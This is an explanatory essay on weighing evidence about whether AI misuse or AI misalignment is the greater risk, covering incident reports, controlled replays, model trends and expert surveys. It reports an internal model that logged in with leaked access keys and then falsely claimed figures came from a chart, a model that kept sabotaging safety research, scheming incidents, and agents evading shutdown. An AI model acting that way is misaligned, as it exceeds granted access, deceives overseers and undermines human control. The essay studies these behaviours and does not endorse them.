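The incident changes the ranking only if misalignment would do between 1.2 and 3 times as much damage as misuse. If it would do twice as much, the incident raises misalignment from 0.40 to 1.00, moving it above misuse at 0.60. If it would do five times as much, misalignment already ranked higher before the incident. If the two would be equally damaging, misuse still ranks higher after a correct update, but counting the incident twice would reverse the order.

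The incident could also raise the belief about misuse, since a criminal could use an agent that is good at breaking into computers. If that belief rose from 60% to 75%, misalignment would have to be 1.5 times as damaging as misuse to rank first. People who update only one of the two beliefs will often overstate how much the comparison has changed.

### Incidents and replays

How much an incident should count depends mostly on how well people who think misalignment is a minor risk can explain it. They would still expect an agent to attack the wrong target occasionally if someone told it to hack, removed its safeguards and accidentally connected it to the internet, so the likelihood ratio for such a case might be 1.5 or 2. The ratio should be higher when an agent crosses a limit during routine work.

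Lemieux and Abouzeid describe such a case from OpenAI's disclosures. An internal model was looking for earnings data for some counties. It searched for leaked access keys and logged in with one, but couldn't get the data. It then gave nine figures that it falsely claimed to have copied from a chart. A sceptic can't blame this on instructions to hack. But the incident did little damage, so it is much stronger evidence that agents use unapproved means than that they will cause a disaster.

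Lemieux and Abouzeid separately rate their confidence that an AI agent acted and their confidence about why it did. For most incidents, they have high confidence that an agent acted, but they have high confidence about the reason for only one entry in their list, an academic experiment on price-setting. The ranking depends heavily on the reason, because the same break-in could come from misalignment, a bad set-up or both.

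Controlled replays are the best available evidence about causes, because researchers can change one detail and see whether the behaviour changes. A replay should change the ratio for the original incident, because multiplying by a separate ratio would count much of the same evidence twice. For example, a break-in's ratio of 2 might rise to 4 if the model still attacks in replays where it has the relevant facts, or fall to 1.5 if adding one clear sentence stops the attack every time.

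Researchers disagree somewhat about how to treat bad behaviour by models that describe a replay as a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend still counting it as important evidence of misalignment, because models often use invalid arguments to justify calling the replay a simulation. Anthropic is more cautious about applying its own replay results to the real world, since the models were right that those replays were simulations. Both positions are reasonable, because the behaviour is good evidence that a model's reasoning is unreliable, but its frequency in a replay is a poor estimate of its frequency in real use.

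### Trends across models

A trend can be stronger evidence than any single incident because it helps show whether developers are solving the problem. This holds only if the models are compared on equally hard tests and aren't simply getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

The trends so far are mixed. Newer Claude models attacked less in replays, while OpenAI's newer models attacked more in UK AISI's exercises. In separate tests, UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6. Someone who looked at only one of these results could become much more or much less worried, but together they justify only a small change.

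*Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected 698 incidents of scheming, which roughly means an AI system covertly pursuing an aim its users don't share. People had posted about these incidents online between October 2025 and March 2026, and the number rose 4.9-fold over that period. Growing discussion doesn't explain the whole increase, because the number of incidents per post about scheming nearly tripled. But the count may also have risen because people used agents more or posted better evidence.

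If agent use also grew 4.9-fold, the rate per hour of work wouldn't have changed. A constant rate wouldn't be evidence that newer models behave worse, though total harm would still grow. The choice between the rate and the total depends on whether the question is about how agents behave or how much damage they do.

### When expected harm doesn't happen

The absence of harm is evidence against a risk only to the extent that harm was likely by now. In Saeri and colleagues' survey of risk specialists, the average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years was 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and about 17% for misalignment. If the risk is spread evenly over the five years, the chance in the first year is below 5% for both. One year without a catastrophe should therefore hardly change either belief, and a person who worries less about one risk because of that year should worry less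 about the other too.

The thoroughness of a search also matters. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious as the four already known, but an earlier search had missed the fourth. If a search finds 80% of serious cases, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 for the claim that exactly one more exists, compared with 0.5 if it finds only half.

Clean test results are weak evidence about rare failures. A model that does nothing harmful in 300 tests could still act harmfully in up to about 1% of similar situations (at 95% confidence), or 10,000 times in a million uses. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety claims need stronger evidence when they rule out more severe outcomes. That is a good rule for deciding when to rely on a system, and it applies equally to claims that a model can't help someone build a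 weapon. But it doesn't change the probability of failure estimated from the 300 tests.

### Measured help to attackers

The most useful evidence about catastrophic misuse would be a trial that compares attackers' success with and without AI. Suppose 20 people each try to carry out a mass attack over ten years, with a 1% chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one success is about 18%. If AI raises each person's chance to 3%, the chance of at least one success rises to about 46%.

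A trial could show whether AI triples success at one stage of an attack, but an attack has several stages, so the overall chance of success may rise much less. A trial in which AI gives no measurable help should lower the estimated risk of misuse, but the result applies only to the models tested. A real attack that clearly depended on AI would be stronger evidence than either trial result.

### Experts and polls

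Expert opinion deserves some weight, but less than the same number of independent opinions would, because panel members read the same incident reports and, in a Delphi study, also see one another's reasons. A person who updates on the reports and then on the panel's opinion of them counts part of the evidence twice. A better method is to start from the panel's estimate and update only on what happened afterwards.

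Saeri and colleagues' panel answered in autumn 2025, before the break-ins of 2026. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 2 would raise the panel's 17% for misalignment to 29%. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.5 would raise its 21% for weapons and cyberattacks to 28.5%. These ratios are invented, but they show that a small difference in how someone judges the year's events can reverse the order.

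The starting points are also rough. Saeri and colleagues describe them as expert belief, not real-world frequencies, and say they are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". The panel's estimates could therefore differ from the platforms' by up to a factor of ten, while its estimates for these two risks differ from each other by a factor of only about 1.2.

A risk estimate also depends on how a team combines expert opinions. If nine experts give a risk a 5% chance and one gives it 95%, the mean is 14% and the median is 5%. The panel published means, and its members disagreed more about misalignment than about familiar risks such as cybercrime. A few very worried members could therefore have raised the misalignment figure considerably.

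Readers also can't add the risks up. The panel gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If these were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But Saeri and colleagues say the catastrophes are probably correlated, and they didn't estimate the combined chance.

Public opinion polls should count for very little. Most people have heard of fraud and few have watched an AI agent work for hours, so a poll would be about as likely to find a majority worried about misuse whether or not misuse is the greater danger, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1. A poll that asks whether people have lost money to a cloned voice should count for more, because respondents are reporting something that happened to them.

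### What both sides expected

Both sides expected criminals to use AI for fraud, so another fraud case hardly affects the ranking unless it is much larger than earlier ones or AI played a new part in it. Both also expected some agents to misbehave in badly configured tests. Anthropic says that its incidents involved kinds of misalignment it already knew about, but that they changed its view of how severe the consequences could be. Someone with similar expectations should raise their estimate of the damage from such behaviour more than their estimate of its frequency.

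An institution's interpretation of an incident isn't a new observation either. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that UK AISI saw its own incident as a sign of "a shift in the risk landscape". That statement may help people understand the incident, but anyone who has already updated on the incident shouldn't update again on the statement.

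### Common mistakes

Counting incidents without weighing their severity can favour either misuse or misalignment. A thousand frauds of $500 each cost $500,000, and Knight Capital lost more than 900 times that in 45 minutes. A list of 698 mostly small misalignment incidents is also weak evidence about catastrophe.

Treating a developer's disclosures as a random sample is a harder mistake to avoid, because nobody publishes a report each time an agent behaves well. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that their 18 incidents include no cases of good behavior, and that only UK AISI reported how many runs it had examined. Developers also change their rules for disclosure. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had thought an incident involving a wiki was similar to incidents it had already shared, and that its disclosure practices needed to expand.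 If OpenAI publishes more cases, its agents may be misbehaving more often, or it may just be reporting more.

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) tested how people handle missing information of this kind. Participants estimated an average after mostly seeing numbers similar to their own. In one task, a participant with the number 130 saw 130, 150 and 110. Those four numbers average 130. The rules implied that the two hidden numbers were below 100 and had an expected average of 70. Including them gives an estimate of 110, and the true answer was 106. Many participants ignored the hidden numbers entirely.

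Drawing participants' attention to what they couldn't see led most of them to correct their mistake, but showing them other people's conflicting answers did not. So asking "what would I not have heard about?" may help more than reading another opinion.

Another mistake is to treat a survey majority as evidence about the risk. If 52% of people fear misuse more than misalignment, that doesn't make misuse 52% likely.

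If "ranks higher" changes meaning partway through an argument, one side can seem to have won when nobody has changed their mind. In the worked example, misuse is still more likely than misalignment after the incident, at 60% against 50%, even where misalignment has the larger expected harm. Someone who claimed only that misuse was more likely is therefore still right.

### Decide in advance what would change the ranking

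People can explain away almost any result once they know it, so it is fairer to write down beforehand how probable the result would be if each claim were true. Koçak and colleagues note that accumulating evidence can settle disagreements about forecasts, while critical tests can narrow disagreements about causes. Someone whose ranking depends on a claim about causes therefore needn't wait years to find out whether that claim is wrong.

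The table lists the evidence that should move a person who ranks the risks by expected harm. "Strong" means a ratio of roughly 4 or more and "moderate" means roughly 2, or the equivalent in the other direction. The ratios are judgements, since nobody has measured them.

| Observation | Moves the ranking towards | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| An agent doing routine work, with clear limits and a correct set-up, knowingly causes serious damage, and outsiders confirm it | Misalignment | Strong |
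| An agent in real use hides from its operators or gets around a shutdown | Misalignment | Strong |
| Harmful actions become more common over several generations of models on equally hard tests | Misalignment | Moderate |
| Repeated trials with the newest models find that AI gives attackers little extra help | Misalignment, because misuse becomes less likely | Moderate |
| A mass attack succeeds and investigators find that it depended on AI | Misuse | Strong |
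| Trials show that AI gets novices past the hardest practical steps of an attack | Misuse | Strong |
| Agents do far more unsupervised work, and thorough outside searches find no serious misaligned actions | Misuse, because misalignment becomes less likely | Moderate |
| Attackers' gains from AI keep outpacing defenders' | Misuse | Moderate |
| Another small fraud, another break-in during a misconfigured test, or another poll | Neither | Close to none |

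A new model that is much better at hacking should raise the estimates for both misuse and misalignment, and the ranking changes only if the lower one rises by a larger factor.
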